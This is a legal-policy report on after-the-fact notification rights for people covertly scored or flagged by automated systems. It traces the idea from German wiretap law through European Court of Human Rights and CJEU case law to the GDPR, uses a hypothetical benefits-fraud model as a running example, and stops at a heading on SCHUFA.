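# Notification rights as an accountability mechanism for opaque AI decisions about people

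## Background: secret decisions and notification after the fact

Notification after the fact means telling people, once a secret measure or decision is over, that it concerned them, without waiting for them to ask. The idea comes from surveillance law. A wiretap works only while its target does not know about it, but a target who never finds out cannot complain that it was unlawful. The same problem arises when an authority or company secretly uses software to score, sort or flag people.

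In this report, a covert decision is a decision, score or flag about a person that somebody makes and uses without that person's knowledge. A flag is an automated output that singles a person out for closer examination. Flags are easy to overlook because many have no visible effect of their own. A person who is refused benefits gets a letter, but an inspector who checks someone's records because of a flag and finds nothing closes the file without writing to them.

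The Netherlands used a system called SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), which linked the files of municipalities, benefits agencies, the tax administration and other bodies to find likely fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. It produced "risk reports" on people and firms. As The Hague District Court explained in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), a risk report meant that its subject was worth investigating. The responsible minister could keep the report for up to two years and give it to police or prosecutors who asked for it and needed it for their work. People who asked could find out whether the register of risk reports held one about them, but the rules did not require anyone to notify people who did not ask, even after an investigation had ended. The court found the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and declared that the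 legislation had no binding effect.

### Not knowing that, and not knowing why

Risk reports were covert, because people did not know they had one unless they asked. They were also opaque, because the state kept the risk models secret, so even people who found out about their report could not learn how the system had arrived at it. The Digital Freedom Fund, which supports lawsuits over digital rights, reports in *The SyRI Victory* that, in the court's view, this secrecy made it impossible for citizens to "defend themselves" against a risk report.

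Opacity and secrecy can occur separately. When a model rejects a bank customer's loan application, the customer knows about the rejection but may never learn the reason. A secret decision can also rest on simple reasoning and need no sophisticated software. In a 2005 Dutch project called Waterproof, which the SyRI judgment describes, officials checked the living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities by comparing their details with water companies' consumption figures. The reasoning is easy to follow, because a household that uses hardly any water may not be living where it says it lives. But a recipient who didn't know about the comparison could not have explained that the meter was broken.

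A right to an explanation addresses opacity, but people cannot use it if they do not know there is anything to explain, so covertness has to be removed first. Removing covertness does not by itself remove opacity. Someone told by letter only that an investigation has ended still has to guess at the reasons.

### Four ways of informing people

Notifying people after the fact is one of several ways to make them aware of what an authority does with their data, and the others fail in different ways.

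Notice in advance, given before or during the processing of people's data, is the normal rule in European data protection. *The Rights of Notification after Surveillance is over*, a legal article by De Hert and Boehm that argues for a general duty to notify, describes how the EU's 1995 data protection directive obliged organisations to inform people even if they had not asked, and even when the data came from somebody else. Such notice is meant to let people assess their position and adapt their behaviour, which is what an investigator fears in a fraud case. The directive did not apply to security-related processing, including surveillance.

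Access on request, which is how SyRI's register worked, depends on the person concerned suspecting enough to ask. Requests can also threaten the secrecy of an investigation. If an agency truthfully answers "we hold nothing" to everyone it is not investigating, the others can infer from a refusal to answer that they are under investigation. The German government saw the same danger in lawsuits when it drafted its surveillance law in 1967, because a suspect could go to court simply to find out whether they were under surveillance.

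General public information, such as a published list of the systems a city uses, is enough for people to debate a system. But they cannot learn from it whether the system selected them, so it does not help a claimant get a wrong address corrected.

Notification after the fact goes to the specific person affected once secrecy is no longer needed, and that person doesn't have to request it. Its weakness is that it comes late. By then the investigator has already read the bank statements, and the person can only seek a ruling that this was unlawful, perhaps compensation, and the deletion or correction of the data before somebody uses them again.

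### Fire alarms and police patrols

Notification matters more under some kinds of oversight than others. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, an article on how the US Congress supervises federal agencies, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished "police patrols" from "fire alarms". With police patrols, Congress itself examines a sample of what agencies do, to find violations and discourage others. With fire alarms, Congress sets up procedures that "enable individual citizens and organized interest groups to examine administrative decisions", accuse an agency and seek a remedy. Wilhelm, Garvey and Davis (2021) quote both definitions in the *Congressional Oversight Manual*, a handbook for members and staff of Congress, and add examples. The yearly budget hearings are a patrol. The response to long waiting times in veterans' health care, which came to light in 2014 through the press and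 an inspector general, began with a fire alarm.

The distinction between fire alarms and patrols also applies to courts and regulators. Complaint-driven oversight is a fire alarm because it starts only when an affected person objects. Own-initiative oversight is a patrol, as when a data protection authority opens a police database and checks a hundred entries without waiting for a complaint.

Wilhelm and colleagues point out that fire alarms let outsiders monitor more activities, and in greater depth, than Congress could on its own. This advantage may be even larger for automated decisions about people, because so many mistakes concern facts that a claimant knows better than any inspector, such as who lives in the flat and when the job ended.

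People can only complain about decisions they know about. A patient who has waited months for an appointment knows about the wait, whatever the hospital's records show, but a claimant who has been secretly flagged doesn't know about the flag. When decisions are secret, a lack of complaints is therefore no evidence that the system works, since few people would complain either way. Notification after the fact is meant to tell people about these decisions so that they can complain.

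Organisations can sometimes challenge a system on behalf of others. Civil rights groups, a trade union and two private individuals brought the case against SyRI and won, but they challenged the legislation as a whole. A lawsuit of that kind can stop a system. It is poorly suited to finding a mistake in one family's file, because the people who could spot the mistake have not seen the file.

### From the wiretap to the police computer, 1968 to 1987

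The legal idea took shape in West Germany. After the Second World War, the occupying powers controlled surveillance of post and telephones there. France, the United Kingdom and the United States kept this power, to protect their troops, until the Federal Republic had its own law. That law, the G10 Act of 13 August 1968, lets the intelligence services restrict the privacy of post and telecommunications that Article 10 of the German constitution, the Basic Law, protects. The European Court of Human Rights recounts this history in *Case of Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), its first examination of the Act.

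The government's 1967 bill ruled out notifying the targets of surveillance. The government argued that surveillance serves a purpose only if the target does not know about it, so notification was "out of the question". For the same reason, the bill barred people from challenging surveillance orders in court. It replaced judicial review with a board of members of parliament and a control commission, now known as the G10 Commission.

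This argument is hard to fault while the tap is running but much weaker afterwards, when it holds only if disclosure would still do damage. On 15 December 1970 the Federal Constitutional Court declared the ban on notification void for cases in which the authorities could inform the person without jeopardising the purpose of the surveillance. From then on the minister responsible had to consider, without waiting for a request, whether to inform the person, either as soon as the measure ended or at regular intervals after that.

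The letter determined which legal remedies a person could use. According to the Strasbourg judgment's account of German law, a person who received one could ask an administrative court to review the surveillance, sue for damages in a civil court, demand the destruction of documents and, if all that failed, turn to the Constitutional Court. Those who received no letter could apply to the commission if they believed they were under surveillance, and then to the Constitutional Court, but the government itself expected few people to use this route.

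The people who brought the 1970 case included a prosecutor, a judge and three lawyers. They did not know whether anyone had ever listened to their calls, though the government later stated that nobody had. The Constitutional Court let them challenge the Act itself because people cannot challenge an individual measure they do not know about.

The Council of Europe, the organisation of European states to which the Strasbourg court belongs, then extended the idea from telephone lines to computers. Its *Recommendation No. R (87) 15*, adopted on 17 September 1987, sets out principles on personal data that the police process automatically. Under Principle 2.2, if the police have collected and stored data about a person without that person's knowledge and do not delete it, they should inform the person "where practicable" that they hold it, as soon as this is no longer likely to prejudice police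 work. The recommendation separately provides for public information about the existence of police files and for access on request, and it asks each state to set up an independent supervisory authority outside the police.

De Hert and Boehm overstate the recommendation when they write that it required notification. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Memorandum to Recommendation No. R (87) 15* (1987) calls it a non-binding instrument, and the United Kingdom reserved the right not to comply with Principle 2.2. The principle also has two large gaps. It covers only data that the police keep, so they can use information about somebody, delete it and never tell that person. It also calls for notification only "where practicable", and the police judge what is practicable. The memorandum explains that this wording is there because street video and similar methods of mass surveillance gather information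 on great numbers of people. That is a fair reason not to notify strangers filmed by a camera, but it applies less to a benefits office, which already knows the name and address of everyone it pays.

### The legal instruments

The rest of this discussion refers repeatedly to several legal texts. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, the home and correspondence, and permits interference only where it has a basis in law and is necessary for aims such as national security or the prevention of crime. Article 13 gives people whose Convention rights have been violated the right to an effective remedy before a national authority. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's general law on personal data and has applied to companies and most public bodies since May 2018. The Law Enforcement Directive, Directive (EU) 2016/680, contains the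 corresponding rules for police and criminal justice authorities.

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, notes that the Act applies only in part so far and will take full effect in 2028. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III until 2 December 2027, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*.

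### An invented example and the links of the chain

Suppose a city pays benefits to 100,000 people and uses a model to give each a fraud score. The model flags 2,000 claimants, and investigators look into each of them in secret. Of these, 500 were flagged only because a housing file still lists former tenants at their old addresses, so the claimants appear to share a home and an income with someone who moved out long ago. The other 1,500 were flagged for other reasons, and some of them may well be committing fraud.

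Each of the 500 claimants could clear up the error in a minute, but none of them knows they were flagged. The city does not know that the cases share an error either, because an investigator who visits a flat and finds no second adult closes only that file. If the investigator instead believes the housing file and stops the payments, the claimant receives a decision and can appeal against it, but may never learn about the flag that led to it.

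The example resembles SyRI, but not every benefits authority says it works this way. In October 2026 a British member of parliament asked how many benefit claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, and how many of those referrals had proved right. The government replied that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (*Social Security Benefits*, UK Parliament, 2026). The word "directly" leaves open whether a model helps officials decide which claims to look at.

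For a letter from the city to put the housing file right, five things have to go well, and a failure at any one of them leaves the later ones with nothing to work on:

- Trigger: some rule must oblige the city to write at all, including to people whose investigation came to nothing.
- Deferral: somebody must decide how long the letter can wait because telling the person now would do harm, and it makes a difference whether that somebody is the investigating office or an independent body.
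- Content: the letter must say enough for the reader to recognise the mistake. "We have reviewed your claim" would not do; "our records show a second adult at your address" would.
- Contest: at least some of the recipients, or somebody acting for them, must write back.
- Correction: the city must trace the objection to the housing file and repair it there, for all 500. If it only amends the record of the person who complained, the other 499 errors stay where they are for the model's next run.

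## What the European Court of Human Rights requires

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights is the oldest rule in European law that might oblige the city to notify people. Its text does not mention notification, but the European Court of Human Rights has developed the duty case by case, starting with a 1978 judgment on German wiretapping. The Court no longer requires notification if the state offers an open remedy, meaning a complaint procedure that anyone who suspects a secret measure can use without proof and without having heard from the authorities first.

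### Germany: a letter unless it would do harm

The five applicants in *Klass* objected that, even after the Constitutional Court's ruling of 1970, German law let the authorities withhold notification where it would jeopardise the surveillance. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this exception in paragraph 58 of its judgment. It reasoned that the threat that prompted the surveillance can last for years or decades after the surveillance ends, and that notification might reveal how an intelligence service works or who its agents are. The Court concluded that a failure to notify does not by itself make surveillance unlawful, and it found no violation. According to its factsheet *Mass surveillance*, it also warned that powers of secret surveillance characterise the police state and are tolerable only where strictly necessary.

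In *Weber and Saravia v. Germany* (2006, paragraph 135), the European Court of Human Rights confirmed that authorities should notify people who were under surveillance once they can do so without jeopardising the purpose of the surveillance. The case concerned a German system that searched international communications in bulk instead of tapping a named suspect, and the Court dismissed the complaint as manifestly ill-founded. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the Court explained what had persuaded it in *Weber* and the earlier *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978). German law provided for notice as soon as it was safe, and an independent body, the G10 Commission, decided whether a person would be notified. Neither reason depends on how many people Germany actually notifies.

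### Bulgaria and Britain: notice becomes one of two options

A non-profit association and a lawyer brought the next case, *Association for European Integration and Human Rights and Ekimdzhiev v. Bulgaria*, which the Court decided in 2007. Bulgarian law did not require the authorities to tell people they had been under surveillance, however long ago it had ended. The Court held in paragraphs 90 and 91 that this was incompatible with the Convention because it made the remedies in Bulgarian law "theoretical and illusory".

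Bulgaria's failure to notify people was only one of six defects. It also lacked an independent body to oversee the system and precise rules on destroying recordings, so the judgment left open whether the failure to notify would have been a violation on its own.

In Kennedy v. the United Kingdom (2010), the Court held that surveillance law does not always have to require notification. The applicant, a former prisoner who campaigned against miscarriages of justice, complained that the authorities had put him under surveillance. British law did not require anyone to notify him at any point. The Court found no violation because anyone in Britain who suspected interception could apply to a special court, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, whether or not they had received notice (paragraph 167).

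The two outcomes are consistent if the purpose of notice is to let people have surveillance reviewed afterwards. The Bulgarian remedies worked only for claimants who knew about the surveillance, whereas the British tribunal was open to claimants who merely suspected it. A man who campaigns against the authorities will readily suspect surveillance, but people with no reason to expect the state's attention are less likely to, and the Court did not have to consider them in Kennedy.

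### Russia and Hungary: neither option

Roman Zakharov, a magazine editor in St Petersburg who chaired the local branch of a press freedom group, sued three mobile phone companies in December 2003. He argued that their equipment let Russia's security service, the FSB, intercept any call without a judge's prior approval. The Russian courts dismissed the case because he could not prove that anyone had intercepted his calls.

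Zakharov had no realistic way of proving it. The Grand Chamber, the Court's seventeen-judge formation for important cases, noted in paragraph 289 that Russia never notified anyone of interception. People found out only if prosecutors used the recordings against them or somebody leaked the information. According to Supreme Court statistics that Zakharov submitted, Russian courts approved 178,149 interception requests under the code of criminal procedure in 2013 and another 416,045 under the law on operational searches.

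The government pointed to four kinds of court proceedings that a target could use. The Court found in paragraphs 293 to 298 that they helped only people who already had information about the interception. Russians could also ask for data about themselves, but only if they already knew the facts of the surveillance. Just one of the court decisions that the government submitted as examples concerned intercepted communications, and the woman in that case had learned of the interception when the state prosecuted her.

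The lack of notification also undermined official inspections. Prosecutors could inspect the FSB's counter-intelligence interceptions only after an individual had complained. The Court reasoned in paragraph 281 that targets were unlikely to complain because they did not know about the interceptions, so in practice these interceptions escaped inspection.

Russia therefore offered neither notice nor an open remedy, and the Grand Chamber found a violation of Article 8. On 12 January 2016, the Court found another violation in Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary, where the law also provided no notice and no formal remedy for abuse.

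### Who may complain without proof

The Strasbourg court could have dismissed Zakharov's case for the same reason the Russian courts did. It normally hears complaints only from people whom a measure has directly affected, and it does not review laws in the abstract. It made an exception in Klass because otherwise a state could take away a person's right by keeping the violation secret.

In the decades after *Klass*, the Court applied this exception in two ways. In some cases it required a "reasonable likelihood" that the security services held information about the applicant. In others it treated the mere existence of a surveillance law as a threat to everyone who used a telephone. *Roman Zakharov* replaced both approaches with a single test (paragraph 171). The Court first asks whether the law could affect the applicant, either because they belong to a group the law targets or because the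 system can reach every user. It then considers whether domestic remedies are effective. If they are not, applicants do not have to show any particular risk. Otherwise, applicants must show that their personal situation potentially exposes them to surveillance.

A state that creates a good open remedy also makes it harder for its residents to challenge the surveillance law in Strasbourg. This is reasonable if the remedy works, since people can use it instead.

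Winning such a case does not tell the applicant what happened. The Grand Chamber examined Russian law as a whole, and Zakharov did not learn from the judgment whether anyone had listened to his calls. The exception has also mostly served applicants with professional reasons to be suspicious, such as lawyers, journalists, campaigners and organisations that follow surveillance law closely. A benefits claimant whose former flatmate still appears in a housing file is unlikely to bring such a case.

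### Sweden and Britain in 2021: bulk interception

On 25 May 2021 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided two cases about bulk interception, in which an agency collects large streams of international communications and filters them with "selectors", such as an email address, before analysts examine what is left. A Swedish foundation brought *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*. *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* followed Edward Snowden's disclosures about British and American surveillance.

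In paragraph 272 of the Swedish judgment, the Court went further than in Kennedy. It wrote that a remedy that does not depend on notice may even protect people better than one that does, because national security exceptions can leave a duty to notify with no practical effect. It expected this problem to be worse in bulk interception, where most targets live abroad and the agency may know who they are but not where they are.

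Sweden's experience supports this argument. Swedish law required the signals intelligence agency, the FRA, to notify people if it had used selectors directly related to them. The notice had to give the date and purpose of the measure and reach them within a month of the end of the mission. The FRA could delay notice for reasons of secrecy, and the duty lapsed if those reasons prevented notice for a year. The Swedish data protection authority reported in 2010 that the FRA had never used the procedure, and in 2021 it was still undisputed that the agency had never notified anyone.

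The Court accepted this lack of notice as legitimate, but only if an effective remedy made up for it. Paragraph 273 sets out what that remedy requires. The complaints body need not be a court, but it must be independent of the executive and follow a fair procedure that, as far as possible, lets both sides argue their case. It must give reasons for its decisions and be able to issue binding orders, for example to stop unlawful interception and destroy the intercepted material.

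In Sweden, anyone, whatever their nationality, could ask the Foreign Intelligence Inspectorate to check whether the FRA had intercepted their communications and, if so, whether it had acted lawfully. The Inspectorate handled 132 such requests between 2010 and 2017 and found nothing unlawful. It told applicants only that it had investigated.

The Court found two faults with this procedure. First, the Inspectorate also supervised the FRA's daily work and gave it access to the cables, so a complaint could require the Inspectorate to judge its own earlier decisions. Second, the Inspectorate gave complainants no reasons. The Court wrote in paragraph 361 that a review without reasons is "too dependent on the initiative and perseverance of appointed officials". Where secrecy prevents the complainant from seeing the reasons, the reviewing body could at least show them to a lawyer with security clearance.

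The Grand Chamber found a violation of Article 8 by fifteen votes to two. Swedish law did not provide an effective review afterwards, did not require the FRA to consider people's privacy before it sent intelligence abroad, and had no clear rule on destroying material that contained no personal data.

The Court considered the Inspectorate's supervision effective. The Inspectorate had carried out 102 inspections by 2017, some of them detailed checks of selectors. The Court still found a violation, which shows that good own-initiative oversight does not excuse a state from giving individuals a proper answer when they complain.

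Sweden changed its law in 2024. In June 2025 the Committee of Ministers, where Europe's governments check that states carry out the Court's judgments, closed the case. The Council of Europe's *Sweden* (2025) lists three improvements, none of which is a working system of notification: a rule on destruction, a duty to consider privacy before sharing intelligence, and an effective independent review after the event.

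Britain also lost in 2021, partly because no independent body authorised its bulk interception. But in the Swedish case, the Grand Chamber cited the British tribunal as proof that states can reconcile security with reliable control afterwards. *UK*, by the freedom of expression organisation ARTICLE 19, criticises the Court for treating notification as unnecessary for an effective remedy and calls the British judgment a poor precedent for privacy. Three judges who voted with the majority in the Swedish case also wanted stricter minimum safeguards.

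The Court has the stronger argument on foreign intelligence, because an agency cannot write to a person whose address it does not know. But the Swedish figures count against both options. A duty to notify produced no letters, and an open remedy attracted 132 requests in eight years, none of which led to a finding of unlawfulness. The FRA may have acted lawfully every time, but the people who asked were given no reasons and so could not tell whether it had.

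### Bulgaria again, Poland and the newest cases

Bulgaria's second defeat is the most informative case for anyone drafting a duty to notify. After 2007 the country set up a National Bureau to control surveillance and required it to notify some of the people affected. In 2009 Bulgaria also gave people a right to claim damages. Two lawyers and two organisations still considered the law inadequate. The European Court of Human Rights' *Information Note on the Court's case-law 258* (2022) records that they did not allege anyone had watched them.

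The Bureau had to notify people only when surveillance had been unlawful. The European Court of Human Rights rejected this restriction in paragraph 349 of Ekimdzhiev and Others v. Bulgaria (2022). Unless a remedy exists that does not depend on notification, the authorities must notify people in all cases, as soon as they can do so without jeopardising the purpose of the surveillance. This matters because, when an authority notifies only victims of unlawful surveillance, nobody else can point out its mistakes until it has recognised them itself.

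People could also ask the Bureau whether they had been under surveillance. If it did not notify them, it answered that they had not been subject to unlawful surveillance, and nobody could challenge that answer. It could mean that there had been no surveillance or that the surveillance had been lawful. It could also mean that the surveillance had been unlawful but the Bureau wanted to keep it secret, in which case the answer would be misleading, as the Court pointed out in paragraph 267.

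The claim for damages did not fill the gap. In more than twelve years, no reported claim succeeded where the claimant only suspected surveillance. Claimants had to name the right defendant from the start, which is difficult without knowing which agency was listening. People who were notified could win damages, but the courts could not order the recordings destroyed.

The Court applied the same rule on notice to stored communications records in paragraph 416. Bulgarian telephone and internet companies had to keep records of their customers' communications for six months, and police and other authorities could consult those records with a judge's approval. The authorities must notify the people concerned in all cases, once it is safe to do so. The duty therefore covers looking someone up in an existing database as well as listening to their calls.

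In Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland (2024), the chair of the Warsaw Bar and four people who worked with non-governmental organisations thought it highly likely that they had been under surveillance. They wrote to the prime minister and the heads of the police and intelligence services, and the services replied that their methods were confidential. Poland did not require anyone to tell people they had been under surveillance, even long afterwards and even when telling them could do no harm. The European Court of Human Rights' press release on the case, *Right to respect for private life of applicants who complained about Polish* (2024), reports three violations of Article 8. The Court accepted the complaint without proof of surveillance, and its guide to the case law cites paragraphs 140 to 146 of the judgment on this point.

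Polish judges had to authorise most surveillance beforehand, but they did not have to check whether there was a reasonable suspicion against the target. The Court held that a later review had to supplement this authorisation. It suggested, for example, a remedy for people who fear that they were under surveillance when no criminal proceedings followed. These people are the least likely to find out on their own, because no trial will disclose the recordings. The claimants in the example whose files an investigator quietly closed are in a similar position.

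Knowing about surveillance is not always enough to have it reviewed either. The Court registry's guide *Terrorism Surveillance measures* (2025), mentioned above, states that judges who authorise covert surveillance must verify the suspicion. It adds that people cannot have the lawfulness and necessity of an authorisation reviewed if the authorities refuse, without a valid reason, to show it to them. The guide cites two judgments of February 2025, Denysyuk and Others v. Ukraine and Romanchenko and Kharazishvili v. Georgia, and an older Russian case.

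In 2026, the European Court of Human Rights ruled on secret measures other than interception. In *Szelényi and Others v. Hungary* (2026), which concerned covert integrity tests, the Court criticised the fact that the person tested could not get information about the test and had no effective access to an independent complaints body. *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria* concerned security agents who join private organisations or professions and conceal whom they work for. These agents may not use covert surveillance equipment (European Court of Human Rights, 2026), but the Court still unanimously found a violation (Vassileva, 2026). One reason was the lack of any remedy against unlawful or unjustified use of the agents, according to ACA-Europe's *Flash News* (2026).

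*Kanev and Bulgarian Helsinki Committee v. Bulgaria* (28 April 2026) comes closest to the problem of a secret score. Bulgaria's security agency refused to say whether it had gathered intelligence on the applicants or held such information in its databases. The Court found a violation of Article 8 because the applicants lacked effective safeguards against arbitrary and unlawful processing. The case concerns what an agency may hold in its files, and the applicants did not have to show that the agency had tapped a telephone.

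### The test, applied to the city

The Court has not published a checklist for notification, but its judgments lead to six questions about a national law:

1. Could the secret measure affect the person who complains? Under paragraph 171 of *Roman Zakharov*, they do not have to prove a particular risk if the remedies at home are ineffective.
2. Must the authorities notify everyone affected as soon as it is safe? Paragraph 349 of the 2022 Bulgarian judgment rules out a duty limited to unlawful measures, unless people have a remedy that works without notice.
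3. Who decides that a letter must wait? The independence of the G10 Commission counted in Germany's favour, as paragraph 288 of *Roman Zakharov* confirms.
4. If the law requires no letters, or the authorities never send any, can anyone who merely suspects something complain? This is the alternative from paragraph 167 of Kennedy.
5. Is the complaints body independent, does it give reasons, and can it issue binding orders? These conditions come from paragraph 273 of the Swedish judgment.
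6. Do the safeguards work in practice? The Court expects governments to support their claims with examples, and in the Bulgarian and Russian cases they had few or none to offer.

The Court weighs the system as a whole, so a "no" at one step does not always decide the case. For example, strong independent authorisation at the start counts in a state's favour.

Suppose the city scores its 100,000 claimants without telling any of them and gives them no way to complain. The model covers all of them, so the first question is easy to answer. The city fails the second because claimants cannot complain. Once an investigator has closed a file, a letter notifying the claimant can no longer spoil that investigation, although the city may worry that the letter would reveal how the model works.

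If the city copied Bulgaria's rule and notified only victims of unlawful investigations, it might send nothing to the 500 claimants whom the model flagged because of the housing file, since an old entry in a file does not necessarily make an investigation unlawful. If the city adopted a full duty to notify but let the investigating office decide how long to delay each letter, it would lack the independent decision that counted in Germany's favour.

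The city could instead send no letters and set up a complaints body. If the body were independent, gave reasons and could issue binding orders, the city could answer questions four and five well. But few of the people the model flagged would use it. If 200 claimants complained and their suspicions were no better than chance, on average four of them would be among the 2,000 whom the model flagged, and only one would be among the 500. Letters to all 2,000 would reach all of the 500. The Court accepts either option as a safeguard against abuse, but letters are far better for finding a mistake in the housing file.

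### What carries over to automated scoring

None of the surveillance judgments discussed here concerns a benefits office that scores claimants. Some of their reasoning applies to such an office directly, and some only by analogy.

Article 8 applies to fraud scoring. In paragraph 372 of the 2022 Bulgarian judgment, the Court treated it as settled that storing data about someone's private life interferes with their rights, whether or not anybody later uses the data. A fraud score based on a person's address, household and income is hard to distinguish from such data. The Hague District Court also relied on Article 8 when it ruled against SyRI. A scoring law therefore needs effective safeguards against abuse, as a surveillance law does.

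The need for a remedy also extends beyond interception. Kanev concerned an agency's files, and in Segerstedt-Wiberg and Others v. Sweden (2006) the Court found that people had no effective remedy for information the security police had stored about them. But both cases involved security services. A court would have less reason to accept secrecy from a benefits office, which has no undercover agents to protect, but it might also consider a fraud score less intrusive than an intelligence file.

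The duty to notify everyone, in the second question, applies here only by analogy, because the Court developed it for interception and for official access to communications records. The claimants could argue that a search through housing, tax and benefits files reveals just as much about a household. The city could reply that claimants know it holds their data and expect it to check their claims, whereas people on the telephone do not expect the state to listen. It could add that anyone who loses money receives a decision and can appeal, though this argument is weakest for claimants whose investigations ended without a decision.

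Applying the rule that people can complain without proof also relies partly on analogy. The claimants are plainly a group that the scoring law targets, but the Court justified the rule in Klass on the ground that the threat of surveillance discourages people from communicating freely. Fear of secret scoring might similarly discourage people from claiming benefits to which they are entitled, but the Court would have to extend its reasoning to cover that effect.

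The argument from bulk interception applies least well to the city, although the two techniques look alike. In both, a computer searches a large population's data and picks out a few people for a human to examine more closely. The Court was more willing to do without notice in bulk interception because the targets are mostly abroad and hard to find, whereas the city can easily find its claimants. The city could still rely on Kennedy, which concerned people within Britain, and argue that an open remedy is enough without notice.

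An older case, Leander v. Sweden (1987), still supports the city's side. A man lost a job at a naval museum after a check against a secret police register that he could not see, and the Court found no violation of the Convention. However, Sweden relied on national security, where states have wide discretion, and the Court has since become more demanding. In the 2021 judgment, it described the lack of power to make binding decisions as a main weakness of the controls in Leander.

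Even if a court applied all six questions to the city, it would mainly ask whether the flagging was lawful and whether officials could abuse it. The binding orders the Strasbourg court has in mind would stop unlawful surveillance and require the destruction of unlawfully obtained material. The 500 claimants instead need the city to remove their former flatmates from the housing file. For that they have to turn to data protection law, which gives people rights over the accuracy of their data.

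## Which automated processing triggers the duty

A legislator who wants the city to notify people has to decide whether it should notify all 100,000 claimants its model scores, the 2,000 it flags, or only the flagged claimants who lose money. With a wiretap, the authorities know whom to notify when it ends because it has a target.

A letter helps most if it goes to the 2,000 flagged claimants, because the flag is the first point at which the city treats them differently from the rest. Notices to all 100,000 claimants would not lead any of them to discover that the housing file still lists a former flatmate. A duty to notify only people who lose money would miss most of the mistakes. If investigators believe the housing file in 50 of the 500 mistaken cases and stop those payments, the other 450 claimants keep their money, but the wrong entry stays in the file and nobody writes to them.

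### Publication for everyone, letters for people singled out

EU law comes closest to this result in paragraph 191 of *La Quadrature du Net and Others*, a judgment issued by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) on 6 October 2020. The CJEU is separate from the human rights court in Strasbourg.

Part of the case concerned a French counter-terrorism law that required telephone and internet companies to run an automated search of all their customers' traffic and location data for links that might point to a terrorist threat. These data show, for example, who contacted whom and from where. The authorities chose the search criteria. The search did not identify anyone, but the authorities could later identify the people whose data matched. The French court that referred the case asked whether EU law allowed such a search without any provision for notifying the people concerned.

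The CJEU held that the authority must publish general information about the search as a whole but does not have to notify people individually about it. If a person's data match the criteria and the authority identifies that person to examine their data more closely, it must notify them individually as soon as doing so no longer jeopardises its work. The court explained in paragraph 190 that people need this notice to request access to their data, to have the data corrected or erased, and to go to court.

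Under this rule, the city would publish a description of its model for the 100,000 and send a letter to each of the 2,000, whether or not they lost anything. Human review would not remove the city's duty. In paragraph 182, the CJEU required a person to re-examine every match before the authorities take a measure against anyone, because automated analysis always has some margin of error, but it still required the letter. In the same paragraph, the court required regular checks that the databases are reliable and up to date, and the city's housing file would fail that check.

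The rule applies only when there is a match and the authority also identifies the person for a closer look, so it may not cover everyone who is flagged. If the city had enough investigators for only 800 of the 2,000, the other 1,200 would have flags on file that the city could still act on a year later, but paragraph 191 does not clearly cover them.

The judgment also does not bind a benefits office directly. It interprets EU rules on the confidentiality of electronic communications, and the CJEU allowed the French search only while a state faces a serious threat to national security. The scope of this limit was open to question even for communications data. The German Bundestag's *On the data protection requirements set out in the CJEU judgment* (2021), a parliamentary briefing, examines whether the limit also rules out permanent automated searches for crimes such as the distribution of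 child abuse images.

The claimants would have a good argument by analogy. The rights to access, correction and a court hearing that justify individual notice belong to everyone whose data EU law protects. The CJEU itself borrowed the distinction between publication and individual notice from its 2017 opinion in another field, on a planned agreement with Canada about air passengers' data. The city could answer that comparing benefits files is milder than searching everyone's communications, which the CJEU called a particularly serious interference. But the city has less reason for secrecy than an intelligence service.

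### What the GDPR gives all 100,000

A benefits office normally falls under the GDPR, which has no rule like paragraph 191. Its Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to tell people what they do with their data, when they collect the data or, if the data come from someone else, usually within a month. In its report on court and regulators' decisions, the Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a think tank, concludes that general transparency duties apply to all profiling and automated decision-making. All 100,000 claimants are therefore entitled to some information, usually a privacy statement, and flagged claimants receive the same statement as everyone else.

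Exceptions can remove even the duty to notify. Under Article 14, an organisation need not tell people about data it obtained from another body if a law expressly provides for obtaining the data and protects the people concerned. Article 23 lets states restrict the duty further for aims that include taxation and social security. The duty is also awkward for individuals to enforce. Häuselmann (2024), in *EU privacy and data protection law applied to AI*, points out that the transparency rules are technically not among individuals' enforceable rights, although the GDPR lists them in its chapter on those rights.

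Organisations must give people more information if they make automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers. Covington's *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025), a law firm's survey of the case law, notes that they must disclose that such decisions exist and provide meaningful information about the logic involved. But this too is information about the system in general, and neither Article 13 nor Article 14 obliges the city to write again when the model flags somebody.

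### Article 22, element by element

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions that a machine makes alone. Each part of the definition of these decisions can exclude the city's flags.

The duty first requires a decision about a particular person. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU reads the term broadly enough to include calculating a score.

To trigger the duty, a decision must rest solely on automated processing, which includes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. A decision still qualifies if an official clicks "approve" on every result. European data protection authorities wrote in 2018 guidelines that, for human review to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated Uber's dismissal of several drivers for alleged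 fraud as solely automated because human involvement was little more than symbolic. The Future of Privacy Forum found that "solely automated" processing in earlier cases also sometimes included human involvement.

The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. Ending someone's benefits has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention as examples of similarly significant effects. Courts decide case by case whether other decisions qualify.

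If all these conditions are met, the organisation may make the decision only when it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the organisation must let people obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision, as Covington sets out. A city would normally rely on a law, and the legislator chooses that law's safeguards. The legislator could include notification, but Article 22 does not require it.

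### When the score is the decision: SCHUFA

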